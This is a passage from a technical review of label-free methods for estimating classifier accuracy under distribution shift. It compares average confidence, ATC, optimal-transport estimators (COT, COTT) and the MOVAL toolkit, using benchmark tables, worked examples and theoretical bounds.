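ATC had the lowest error in every row, even without temperature scaling. Its largest relative advantage was on natural ImageNet shifts, where scaled ATC was off by an average of 0.80 points over only four target sets, compared with 6.02 for AC and 5.76 for DoC. AC's error on the satellite images is also uncertain, because it had a standard deviation of 12 points over the four training runs. With a ResNet, it was 5.03.

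ATC remained inaccurate on unseen subpopulations. On Nonliving-26, it reduced the estimation error from about 30 points to 18.26, which is too large for deciding whether to use a classifier.

Garg and colleagues also compared ATC with the regression form of DoC on unseen subpopulations. They fitted the regression on labelled shifted images of familiar subpopulations, whereas ATC used no labelled shifted data. With confidence as the score, ATC's error was 0.6 to 3.6 points lower than DoC's on three of the four BREEDS datasets. On the fourth, Nonliving-26, ATC's error was higher, at 19.37 points compared with 18.13 for DoC.

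#### When temperature scaling hurts

Temperature scaling raised ATC's error on synthetic ImageNet shifts from 2.61 to 4.89 points with the DenseNet, and from 2.12 to 5.06 with the ResNet. On natural shifts, it lowered the error for both networks.

Temperature scaling can affect ATC because it can change the order of the scores. Suppose one input has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The second has the higher confidence. With a temperature of 2, the confidences become 0.52 and 0.47. A threshold between the two confidences would count only the second input as correct before scaling, and only the first after scaling.

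Temperature scaling is fitted to improve the probabilities on the source, which doesn't guarantee that ATC's two kinds of mistake will balance better on the target. With confidence as the score, scaling did reduce the error on the same synthetic shifts, from 3.34 to 2.53 points with the DenseNet. In two-class problems, neither scaling nor the choice between confidence and negative entropy changes the order of the examples by score, so the scaled and unscaled errors are identical on the online comments, which the model classifies as toxic or not.

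#### Evidence that errors cancel

Another estimator in the benchmark helps explain ATC's results. It divides the source predictions into ten confidence bins, measures the accuracy in each, and averages these accuracies, weighting each by its bin's share of the target predictions. This estimate would be right if accuracy at each confidence level were the same on source and target, as in the calibrated example above, where it would give the correct 72.5%.

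After temperature scaling, however, its MAE was 6.50 points on natural ImageNet shifts and 31.53 on the unseen subpopulations of Nonliving-26, both slightly worse than AC. Using only ten bins is unlikely to explain an error of more than 30 points, so accuracy at a given confidence must have changed considerably on at least some of these targets.

ATC with confidence as the score had an error of only 2.17 points on the natural ImageNet shifts. This is more likely because the larger fall in its estimate roughly matched the accuracy lost at each confidence level than because the relationship between confidence and accuracy stayed stable. Nothing guarantees a similar match on a new kind of shift.

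### A model in which the threshold stays valid

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works for one simple kind of shift. Their model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and two features:

- The invariant feature always has the same sign as the label. In the example below, it is spread evenly between 1 and 5 for class +1, and between −5 and −1 for class −1.
- The spurious feature is either +1 or −1. It usually agrees with the label on the source, but how often it agrees can change on the target.

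Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label for 80% of source inputs, and a classifier computes

z = invariant feature + 2 × spurious feature

The classifier predicts the sign of z with confidence 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)). Confidence rises with |z|, so a threshold on confidence is equivalent to a threshold on |z|.

For inputs of class +1 (class −1 is the mirror image), z lies between 3 and 7 when the spurious feature agrees with the label, so the prediction is always right. When the spurious feature disagrees, z lies between −1 and 3, and the prediction is wrong if the invariant feature is below 2. This happens for a quarter of the disagreeing inputs, which make up 20% of the source data, so the source error rate is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%.

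A threshold of |z| = 0.5, a confidence of 0.62, puts 5% of source inputs below it. These are the disagreeing inputs whose invariant feature is between 1.5 and 2.5. Half of the predictions on them are right, but there are as many wrong predictions above the threshold, those with an invariant feature between 1 and 1.5, as right ones below it.

Now suppose the spurious feature disagrees with the label for 60% of target inputs. The error rate is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, and the share of inputs below the threshold is also 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. ATC and accuracy are both 85%. The same calculation works for any share of disagreeing inputs, because:

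- only disagreeing inputs cause errors;
- only disagreeing inputs lie below the threshold;
- the shift changes how common these inputs are but not how their invariant features are distributed.

AC is 84.2% on this target, which is close to the true accuracy. But multiplying both of the classifier's weights by 3 would raise AC to 93.3% without changing any prediction, while ATC would stay at 85%. In Garg and colleagues' own simulation, ATC matched the accuracy as the spurious correlation varied, while AC and DoC failed because the classifier was poorly calibrated.

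The theorem covers every classifier of this kind that gives the invariant feature a positive weight. It also bounds the error from using a finite source sample. If the spurious feature has a positive weight too, this bound depends on how many disagreeing inputs the source contains. With 10,000 source inputs, there is a 95% probability that ATC is within 5 points of the target accuracy if 20% of the inputs disagree, and within 10 points if 5% do. The threshold is less reliable when disagreeing inputs are rare in the source, even if they are common in the target.

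#### When the invariant feature has a narrower range

The result depends on the distribution of the invariant feature staying the same. Garg and colleagues point out that ATC can be too high if its range shrinks. In the next table, the spurious feature still disagrees with the label for 20% of inputs, but the upper end of the invariant feature's range falls. (The ranges are for class +1.)

| Range of invariant feature | Disagreeing inputs that are wrong | Disagreeing inputs below the threshold | Accuracy | ATC |
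|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (source) | 25% | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 to 3 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 to 2.25 | 80% | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| 1 to 2 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Shrinking the range to 3 doesn't harm ATC. It removes only inputs that the classifier gets right with scores above the threshold, so the correct predictions below the threshold still balance the wrong ones above it. Shrinking the range below 2.5 starts to remove correct predictions below the threshold, while the wrong ones above it remain. At 2, no correct predictions remain below the threshold, and ATC overestimates accuracy by 10 points. If the spurious feature also disagreed with the label for 60% of inputs, accuracy would be 40% and ATC's estimate would be 70%.

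A change at the lower end of the range can instead make ATC underestimate accuracy. If the range is 1.5 to 5 and 60% of inputs disagree, accuracy is 91.4% but the ATC estimate is 82.9%, because the shift has removed the wrong predictions above the threshold and left the correct ones below it.

In both cases, the classifier and the relation between the features and the label are unchanged. Even pure covariate shift can therefore make ATC overestimate or underestimate accuracy.

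### Later tests, and where averaging did better

Li and colleagues retested ATC on three tasks, using classifiers trained with unbalanced classes. Two tasks used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and each was tested under 95 kinds of corruption. The third tested a skin lesion classifier on seven collections of images from other institutions.

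Over the three tasks, ATC had an average error of 4.38 points, compared with 7.33 for AC after temperature scaling and 10.40 for DoC. Applying temperature scaling before ATC barely changed its error (4.45), while using a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced it to 3.50. These results support the earlier ranking of ATC above AC and DoC, but most of the shifts were again artificial corruptions of small photographs.

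AC did better than ATC in some of Li and colleagues' tests on medical image segmentation, in which a model classifies every point of a scan. For prostate scans from other institutions, AC had an average error of 0.0 points after temperature scaling and 0.5 without it, compared with 0.6 for ATC. For heart scans from other sites, ATC had the lower error, at 0.0 compared with 0.4 for AC. Accuracy in these tasks is often close to 100%, since most of each scan is easily recognised background. ATC's threshold then depends on a tiny share of the points, which may explain why it had no consistent advantage.

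ATC also did worse than AC once in its original benchmark, on the microscope images classified by a ResNet. After temperature scaling, ATC's error was 5.63 points and AC's was 5.21. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of ATC's error over the four training runs (0.55), so it is weak evidence that AC is better there.

Deng and colleagues tested whether the estimates correctly rank different models by accuracy on the same target, which matters when choosing between models. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is exactly right. ATC's correlation averaged 0.942 on ImageNet and 0.788 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.809 and 0.592 for mean confidence. On the more varied real-world shifts in WILDS, ATC's correlation was 0.551, slightly below the 0.567 for mean confidence, and neither would be a dependable way to choose a model there.

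## Matching confidences to expected labels by optimal transport

AC, DoC and ATC all reduce each output to a single score, so they ignore which classes the classifier predicts. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, and it now labels 90% of the target images "dog" with high confidence. If the target still has as many cats as dogs, the classifier must be wrong on at least 40% of the images, but its mean confidence does not reflect this. Lu and colleagues proposed confidence optimal transport (COT), which compares the outputs with the expected class proportions, so it can detect such errors.

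### Least-cost matching

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one collection of items onto another at the lowest total cost. When both collections have the same number of items, the solution is a one-to-one matching, like pairing ten bakeries with ten cafés to minimize the total delivery distance. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the best matching.

COT matches the softmax vectors for the n target inputs to n labels in the same proportions as on the source. Each label is written as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. The cost of matching a softmax vector to a label is the largest difference between their entries. Because probabilities sum to 1, this cost equals 1 minus the softmax probability of the label's class. For example, the cost of matching the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.3 for the first class, 0.8 for the second and 0.9 for the third.

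The average cost is COT's estimate of the error rate:

COT error = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ p_m(i)(xᵢ)

Here m(i) is the class of the label matched to input xᵢ in the matching with the lowest total cost. The earlier paper *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used half the sum of the absolute differences between entries as the cost, which gives the same numbers.

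Lu and colleagues prove that AC's error estimate, 1 minus the mean confidence, is the transport cost of moving every softmax vector to its own predicted label. No other label is nearer, because the predicted class has the highest probability. AC's estimate is therefore the lowest cost that any set of labels could give, which helps explain why AC so often underestimates the error.

COT fixes the class proportions in advance, so some confidence vectors may have to be matched to a label farther away than the nearest one. Its error estimate is therefore never lower than AC's. A higher estimate helps only if AC's is too low. For an underconfident model, such as ConvNeXt on ordinary ImageNet images, AC already overestimates the error, and COT overestimates it by at least as much.

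### A worked example

Suppose a two-class classifier gives four target inputs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for class 1, so it predicts class 1 every time. The source data had equal numbers of each class, so COT matches these four predictions to two labels of each class.

| Probability of class 1 | Cost to predicted label | Label in the cheapest even split | Cost to that label |
|---|---|---|---|
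| 0.9 | 0.1 | Class 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Class 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Class 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Class 2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.25 | | 0.40 |

AC estimates an error of 25% and COT an error of 40%. COTT, the thresholded version, uses the fraction of costs that reach a threshold instead of their average. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the four costs reach it, so COTT estimates an error of 50%.

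If the target does contain two inputs of each class, two predictions are wrong and the error is 50%. COTT's estimate is then exact, COT's is 10 points too low and AC's is 25 points too low. But if three of the four inputs belong to class 1, the error is 25%, so AC's estimate is exact and COTT's is 25 points too high.

### When COT equals AC, and when it is too high

If the classifier already predicts the classes in the expected proportions, the optimal matching gives every vector its own predicted label, and COT equals AC. So COT doesn't improve on AC when errors cancel in the class counts. For example, if cats and dogs were equally common, a classifier that confidently called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would always be wrong, but both AC and COT would estimate an error near zero. If the X-ray classifier misses as many cases of pneumonia on portable machines as it falsely reports,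 COT will overestimate its accuracy there as much as AC does.

COT can also overestimate the error of a calibrated classifier. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and the inputs contain no information about who is ill, so a classifier correctly gives every patient probabilities of 0.6 for healthy and 0.4 for ill. It always predicts "healthy" and is wrong 40% of the time, as AC estimates. COT matches 60% of the patients to "healthy" at a distance of 0.4 and the other 40% to "ill" at a distance of 0.6, so it estimates an error of 48%. Calibration on the target therefore doesn't guarantee that COT is unbiased, as it does for AC.

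### Pseudo-label shift

Pseudo-label shift is the distance between the class proportions that the classifier predicts on the target and the true ones:

pseudo-label shift = ½ Σₖ |predicted shareₖ − true shareₖ|

In the example with cats and dogs, the pseudo-label shift is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The true error rate can't be lower than this, because every surplus prediction of a class must be wrong. If the class proportions haven't changed, as COT assumes, one can compute the shift just by counting predictions, and any error estimate below it must be too low. COT's own estimate can fall below it. In the worked example, the pseudo-label shift is 50%, but COT estimates an error of 40%.

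Lu and colleagues measured pseudo-label shift on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and found that it correlated strongly with the size of AC's error, which they use as their measure of miscalibration. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. For example, if the pseudo-label shift is 60% and AC estimates an error of 20%, that estimate must be at least 40 points too low. Small shifts do not imply a minimum error in this way, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have only empirical evidence for the relation. The errors of COT and COTT depended much less on pseudo-label shift, but the test favoured these methods because the class proportions in these datasets are the same on source and target.

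#### A lower bound that does not need calibration

If the class proportions are unchanged, COT's error estimate is at least half the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the classifier is. The proof has two steps:

1. To reach the expected proportions, a share of the vectors at least as large as the pseudo-label shift must go to a label other than their own prediction.
2. Each of these costs at least 0.5, because a class that the classifier didn't predict has a probability of at most one half.

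COT comes close to this minimum only when the reassigned vectors are almost tied between two classes. If they are very confident, each has a transport cost of nearly 1. For a classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 1, AC estimates zero error, while COT equals the full pseudo-label shift.

This helps to reconcile the two papers on COT. In the earlier paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that the classifier must be calibrated, since overconfidence would make COT underestimate the error. The later paper describes COT as robust to miscalibration. Overconfidence lowers the transport cost of vectors that keep their own label, but raises the cost of those that COT reassigns. COT is therefore robust to overconfident errors only when they distort the class counts.

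The bound also does not limit how far COT's estimate can fall below the true error. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, the pseudo-label shift is zero, so the bound is also zero.

#### If the class proportions do change

The bound gets weaker if the true class proportions differ between source and target. Lu and colleagues show that one must then subtract the distance between them:

COT error ≥ ½ × pseudo-label shift − distance between source and target proportions

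With a pseudo-label shift of 40%, a change of 10 points in the class proportions reduces the guaranteed minimum from 20% to 10%, and a change of 20 points reduces it to zero.

COT also counts a real change in the class proportions as error. If dogs go from 50% to 80% of the images, a classifier that is always right and always certain gets an estimated error of 30%. One could match to estimated target proportions instead, but estimating them requires further assumptions.

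### The threshold in COTT

COTT sets its threshold on the matching costs much as ATC sets one on scores:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source data that it did not see in training. Match the softmax vectors to labels in the source proportions and record the cost of each match.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of costs at or above t equals the source error rate.
3. Match the target's softmax vectors to labels in the source proportions. The estimated error is the share of costs at or above t.

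Lu and colleagues introduced the threshold because many of the costs are close to zero even on targets where the classifier does very badly, and these lower the average. Counting the costs above a threshold gives a higher error estimate in these cases. When nearly all the costs are close to zero, averaging and counting give similar estimates.

COTT is closely related to ATC with confidence as its score. If the classifier predicts the classes in the right proportions on the source, every source vector keeps its predicted label, at a transport cost of 1 minus its confidence. Both methods then set their threshold at the same confidence. On the target, reassigning labels can't lower the total cost below that of the predicted labels. With two classes, it can't lower the cost of any single vector either, so with the same threshold, COTT's error estimate is at least as high as ATC's.

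The threshold can also magnify the effect of a small mismatch in the class proportions. Suppose a vector gives one class a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45. Reassigning it from the first class to the second raises its transport cost from 0.45 to 0.55. That adds 0.1 to COT's total, but with a threshold of 0.5 it adds a full error to COTT's count.

### Computing time and sample size

The time needed to find the best matching grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Lu and colleagues therefore split large target sets into batches of at most 10,000 inputs, drawn at random with replacement, and average the estimates. A batch of 10,000 takes them about 10 seconds, so 50,000 inputs would take about 20 minutes in a single matching and under a minute in five batches.

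Small batches make COT's estimates less accurate. In the earlier paper, Lu and colleagues varied the number of target images from 100 to 10,000. COT beat ATC with 1,000 or more images, but it did badly with only one or two images per class and worked best with at least ten. ATC was insensitive to the number of images.

This happens because a random sample contains more of some classes than others, even if all are equally common, and COT treats the imbalance as error. For a classifier that is always right and always certain, the estimated error on 10,000 random images would be about 1% with ten equally common classes and about 13% with 1,000. The effect should be smaller for real classifiers, because reassigning a less certain output adds less to the estimate. COTT's threshold should also offset some of it if the source batch is the same size.

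### The benchmark of Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues tested both estimators on 17 combinations of dataset and shift. They trained each classifier three times, using ResNets for images and a small language model for text, and applied temperature scaling fitted on source data. The table gives the MAE in percentage points for most combinations. ATC uses negative entropy.

| Target sets | AC | ATC | COT | COTT |
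|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 5.97 | 3.15 | 5.41 | 3.33 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | 9.10 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic shifts | 10.83 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.50 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 10.34 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| Entity-13, unseen subpopulations | 29.61 | 9.49 | 15.90 | 5.46 |
| Entity-30, unseen subpopulations | 27.57 | 8.57 | 15.11 | 5.94 |
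| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Tissue slides | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Microscope images | 5.21 | 6.86 | 3.25 | 5.82 |
| Product reviews | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT had a lower estimation error than AC in all 17 combinations. On unseen subpopulations, its estimation error was roughly half of AC's, but ATC did better than COT. COTT had the lowest estimation error of all methods tested in 11 of the 17 combinations, including every one from BREEDS. On Nonliving-26, ATC sometimes estimated an error of around 10% when the true error was close to 100%. COT and COTT avoided such severe underestimates.

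COTT did worse than AC on the microscope images and the online comments. On the comments it was off by 4.68 points, compared with 1.54 for AC. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the class proportions, which made COTT overestimate the error. That can't be the whole explanation, because COT relies on the same proportions and was off by only 1.23 points. The threshold probably magnified the mismatch, as in the example vector with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

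In the published results, the row for unseen subpopulations in Living-17, which the table above leaves out, repeats the Entity-13 averages for every method except COTT. The standard deviations differ, so this is probably a copying error. The published claim that COTT beats ATC by at least 4 points on all the sets of unseen subpopulations is also wrong. On Entity-30, COTT's error is 5.94 and ATC's is 8.57, a difference of 2.63 points.

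Lu and colleagues also repeated 13 of the tests after slightly changing the target's class proportions at random. COTT still had the lowest error in ten of them, but on synthetic CIFAR-10 shifts its error was 4.00 points, higher than COT's (2.76) and ATC's (3.13). For unseen subpopulations in Living-17, the errors in this experiment were 25.72 for AC, 11.48 for ATC, 16.94 for COT and 9.31 for COTT. If the figures missing from the original tests are similar, COTT leads ATC there too, but by only about 2 points.

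### Later tests

Researchers proposing rival estimators have since retested COT and COTT, with less consistent results. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* compared them on 18 groups of target sets, using image classifiers saved at different stages of training. COTT had an average error of 6.72 points, compared with 7.65 for COT, about 8.5 for ATC and 12.30 for AC. The paper's own method averaged 6.53, but it also needs the vision-language model CLIP.

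COTT's lead over COT comes entirely from BREEDS, which supplied eight of the 18 groups. On those eight, COTT's average error was 4.8 points and COT's was 7.7. On the other ten, the average error was 7.6 for COT, 8.2 for COTT and 10.0 for AC. COTT did particularly badly on handwritten digits, where its error was 13.81 points and AC's was only 1.97. On satellite images, COTT's error was 8.76, compared with 4.00 for AC and 2.33 for ATC.

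The errors on corrupted CIFAR images were also much larger than Lu and colleagues had found. COT's error on CIFAR-100 was 13.73 points, compared with 2.09 in their results. Using classifiers from different stages of training may account for some of this difference. The ranking of methods on the same data can even reverse when the classifiers differ. AC easily beat ATC on the handwritten digits here but lost to it by more than 11 points in Garg and colleagues' benchmark.

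Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, tested COT but not COTT, and on a wider range of shifts.

| Target sets | AC | DoC | ATC | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, synthetic shifts | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 |
| Office objects in a new type of image (Office-31) | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 |
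| Research papers from other years (ogbn-arxiv) | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 12.09 |

COT did best where the other estimators were far off. On Office-31 its error was 11.40 points, which is still large but less than a third of AC's. On ImageNet-V2, however, it had the largest error of the estimators tested. That set has only ten images for each of its 1,000 classes, so chance differences between the images and the expected labels may have contributed. In the research-paper task, the classifiers assign each paper in a network to a subject. The mix of subjects may well change over the years, which would violate COT's assumption. COT's error was also about 31 points on one of the four classifiers, but even on the other three it did worse than both AC and DoC.

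Deng and colleagues measured how well the estimates track accuracy across target sets, not how close they are to it. COT's R² averaged 0.971 over their tests, compared with 0.891 for ATC and 0.863 for mean confidence. Only the nuclear norm did better, at 0.984. It is high when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes, but unlike COT it isn't itself an estimate of accuracy, and converting it into one requires labelled shifted data.

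COT also ranked different models on the same target more consistently than ATC did. Its rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.879 on ImageNet, 0.850 on CIFAR-10 and 0.814 on WILDS. ATC's was higher on ImageNet but lower on the other two.

Class transport distance, another measure in the comparison, does not use confidence. It is the transport cost between the predicted class proportions and equal proportions, which is the pseudo-label shift computed by assuming that all classes are equally common. Its average R² was 0.935, higher than ATC's. On balanced test sets, counting the predictions in each class can therefore track accuracy better than a confidence threshold.

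This advantage disappeared when Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer than others in corrupted ImageNet images. Class transport distance did poorly at every level of imbalance they tested. COT remained reliable as long as the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, and became less reliable below that. Mean confidence and DoC, which assume nothing about class proportions, stayed closely related to accuracy throughout.

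## Choosing the score

AC and DoC use confidence as their score, and ATC can use either confidence or negative entropy. Other scores are possible, and the choice can change the accuracy estimate for the same classifier and data.

### Five scores for one input

The table gives five scores and their values for two softmax vectors over three classes. A higher score is meant to indicate that the prediction is more likely to be right. Here p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest probabilities.

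| Score | Formula | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | maxₖ pₖ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Negative entropy | Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | −0.67 | −0.95 |
| Margin | p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Doctor | 1 − 1 / Σₖ pₖ² | −0.92 | −1.27 |
| Energy | T log Σₖ exp(zₖ / T) | Depends on the logits | Depends on the logits |

The vectors (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats (units of entropy for the natural logarithm). The second has higher entropy because its remaining probability is spread over more classes. Negative entropy and Doctor therefore rank the first vector higher, while the margin ranks the second higher because its top two probabilities differ by 0.4 rather than 0.2.

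If both vectors were the true class probabilities, both predictions would be right 60% of the time, and confidence would be the only score needed. Other scores can help only if the probabilities are wrong and the smaller probabilities indicate how wrong they are.

Doctor comes from research on detecting misclassified inputs. The sum Σₖ pₖ² is the probability that two classes drawn independently from the vector are the same. The original score is higher for less certain predictions, so Li and colleagues reverse its sign, as in the table.

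Energy comes from research on detecting inputs unlike the training data, and it is the only one of the five scores that can't be computed from the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 5. With T = 1, energy equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the confidence, so it nearly equals the largest logit for confident predictions.

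The margin has received less attention in accuracy estimation. Garg and colleagues mention a similar comparison of the top two classes, used in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, but tested ATC only with confidence and negative entropy.

### What each estimator needs from a score

AC uses the mean score as its estimate of accuracy, so the score must be on the scale of a probability, and rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 isn't enough. For example, Li and colleagues use a normalised version of negative entropy, 1 + Σₖ pₖ log_K pₖ, which is 0 when all K classes are equally likely and 1 when the classifier is certain. If a two-class classifier makes every prediction with a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its mean normalised score is 0.53, so AC would underestimate its accuracy by 37 percentage points.

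DoC is less strict, because a constant gap between the score and accuracy cancels. It still requires the mean score to fall by as many points as accuracy does. (A regression on labelled shifted data removes this requirement too.)

ATC uses only the ranking of examples by score, so Σₖ pₖ² would work as well as the Doctor score, and energy needs no rescaling. COT doesn't use a score of this kind, because its transport cost depends on the probability of whichever label it assigns to an example.

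In two-class problems, confidence, negative entropy, the margin and Doctor rank inputs identically. If the predicted class has probability c, the margin is 2c − 1 and Doctor's Σₖ pₖ² is c² + (1 − c)². Both rise as c goes from 0.5 to 1, as does negative entropy. The four scores therefore give the same ATC estimate, apart from ties. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, ATC's error was the same with confidence and negative entropy, at 7.73 points on Camelyon17 (the tissue slides) and 2.30 points on CivilComments (the online comments). Energy can give a different estimate, because two inputs with the same probabilities can have different logits.

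### Confidence or entropy in ATC

With more than two classes, the choice of score can matter a great deal. The table gives ATC's MAE in points after temperature scaling. Garg and colleagues used DenseNets for the image sets shown here, and Lu and colleagues used ResNets.

| Target sets | Confidence (Garg) | Entropy (Garg) | Confidence (Lu) | Entropy (Lu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 2.17 | 0.80 | 3.57 | 2.60 |
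| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 2.53 | 4.89 | 1.59 | 3.41 |
| Entity-13, unseen subpopulations | 10.28 | 6.63 | 14.54 | 9.49 |
| Entity-30, unseen subpopulations | 14.30 | 10.57 | 13.46 | 8.57 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 20.12 | 18.26 | 19.93 | 16.56 |

In both studies, entropy did better than confidence on natural ImageNet shifts but worse on synthetic ones. Someone who chose between them using corrupted images would therefore have picked the worse score for the natural shifts. Entropy was also clearly better on unseen subpopulations.

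The differences probably arise because a shift can spread the smaller probabilities over more classes without changing the largest one. Suppose ATC's threshold is 0.55 for confidence and −0.8 for negative entropy. If a shift turns outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) into (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), they still pass the confidence threshold but not the entropy one. ATC with entropy then gives a lower accuracy estimate, which helps if accuracy has fallen and hurts otherwise.

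Temperature scaling reduces entropy's advantage over confidence. In Garg and colleagues' main results, entropy had lower error than confidence in all 19 multi-class comparisons before scaling, but in only 12 after it. At a very low temperature, the order of the confidences depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits. Raising the temperature gives the other logits more weight, so confidence picks up some of the information that entropy already uses, which may explain why the advantage shrinks.

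### Averaging entropy

Guillory and colleagues tested an entropy version of DoC, the difference of entropies (DoE):

DoE = mean entropy on the source − mean entropy on the target

DoE is negative if the classifier becomes less certain. It is measured in nats, so a regression fitted to labelled corrupted images was used to convert it into a fall in accuracy. On natural ImageNet shifts, DoE had an error of 7.5 points, compared with 5.0 for DoC with the same kind of regression. Even the direct form of DoC, which needs no regression, had an error of 7.2 points.

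On ImageNet-A, DoE did about as badly as AC. Fitting the regression on natural shifts reduced DoE's error to 37.1 points, but DoC's error with the same fit was 29.3.

Entropy did worse than confidence when the scores were averaged, but better when used in ATC on natural ImageNet shifts. This may be because, with 1,000 classes, predictions with the same confidence can have very different entropies. A prediction with confidence 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 nats if one other class has the remaining probability, but 4.15 nats if the other 999 classes share it equally. An average gives the second prediction six times as much weight as the first, whereas ATC counts each prediction at most once, however high its entropy.

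Deng and colleagues also found that mean entropy tracked accuracy slightly less well than mean confidence. Across all their tests of one model on many target sets, the average R² was 0.851 for entropy and 0.863 for confidence. Entropy was also worse for ranking different models on the same target, with an average rank correlation of 0.580, compared with 0.656 for confidence.

### MOVAL: comparing and combining scores

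MOVAL, the tool that Li and colleagues developed, separates the choice of score from the choice of estimator. It works in three steps:

1. Compute confidence, normalised negative entropy, Doctor or energy for each input.
2. Adjust the scores on labelled source data so that the estimated accuracy matches the measured accuracy. The adjustment can be a temperature, DoC's constant, ATC's threshold, or a temperature followed by a threshold.
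3. Apply the same adjustment to the target scores and compute the estimate.

Doctor and energy scores don't lie between 0 and 1, so MOVAL rescales them using their lowest and highest unadjusted values and clips anything outside that range. It chooses the temperature that makes the mean score equal source accuracy, rather than the one that minimises the negative log-likelihood, so even a score that isn't a probability can have the right average on the source. MOVAL can also fit separate parameters for each predicted class.

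For metrics other than accuracy, MOVAL needs a probability for every class. It gives the predicted class its adjusted score. It divides the remainder equally among the other classes, or gives them zero if it uses a threshold. Li and colleagues also tried reconstructing the smaller probabilities with a temperature, but neither approach was consistently better in their initial experiments.

#### Which score did best

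The next table gives the MAE in points on their three classification tasks, with one set of parameters for all classes. As before, the classifiers were trained on many more images of some classes than of others.

| Target sets | Estimator | Confidence | Entropy | Doctor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 95 corruptions | Mean score, unadjusted | 32.6 | 30.5 | 36.3 | 29.4 |
| | Mean score after temperature scaling | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 13.5 |
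| | ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 95 corruptions | Mean score, unadjusted | 46.7 | 55.6 | 64.8 | 5.4 |
| | Mean score after temperature scaling | 6.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| | ATC | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Skin lesions, seven other collections | Mean score, unadjusted | 20.8 | 15.9 | 20.1 | 41.8 |
| | Mean score after temperature scaling | 11.0 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| | ATC | 8.3 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.9 |

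The best score depended on the estimator. When MOVAL averaged temperature-scaled scores, Doctor did best in all three tasks and energy did worst. With ATC, energy did best in two tasks, and confidence, entropy and Doctor gave similar errors. Energy's advantage on skin lesions is based on only seven target sets, and the standard deviations there were 3 to 5 points.

The unadjusted mean energy was off by 5.4 points on CIFAR-100 but by 41.8 on skin lesions. The low error on CIFAR-100 is probably luck, because rescaling by the lowest and highest values has nothing to do with accuracy.

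(The averages given earlier for these tasks, 4.38 points for ATC and 7.33 after temperature scaling, combine all four scores. With confidence alone, they would be about 4.3 and 6.5.)

#### The ensemble

MOVAL Ensemble averages the adjusted probabilities from three combinations of score and estimator. Its errors were 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 on skin lesions. Its average error over the three tasks was 3.09 points, 36% lower than the best existing method's 4.86.

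Most of this gain came from the class-specific parameters, not from combining scores. ATC with temperature-scaled Doctor scores and class-specific parameters had errors of 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 points, an average of 3.2. The ensemble lowered the average by only about 0.1 points and was slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

The better argument for an ensemble is that nobody can identify the best score for a new target without labels. However, Li and colleagues used different combinations for different tasks and metrics, so users still have to choose a combination. If they chose theirs by comparing errors on the shifted data, the reported results are somewhat optimistic. Testing one fixed combination on new tasks would show whether the ensemble does as well without that choice.

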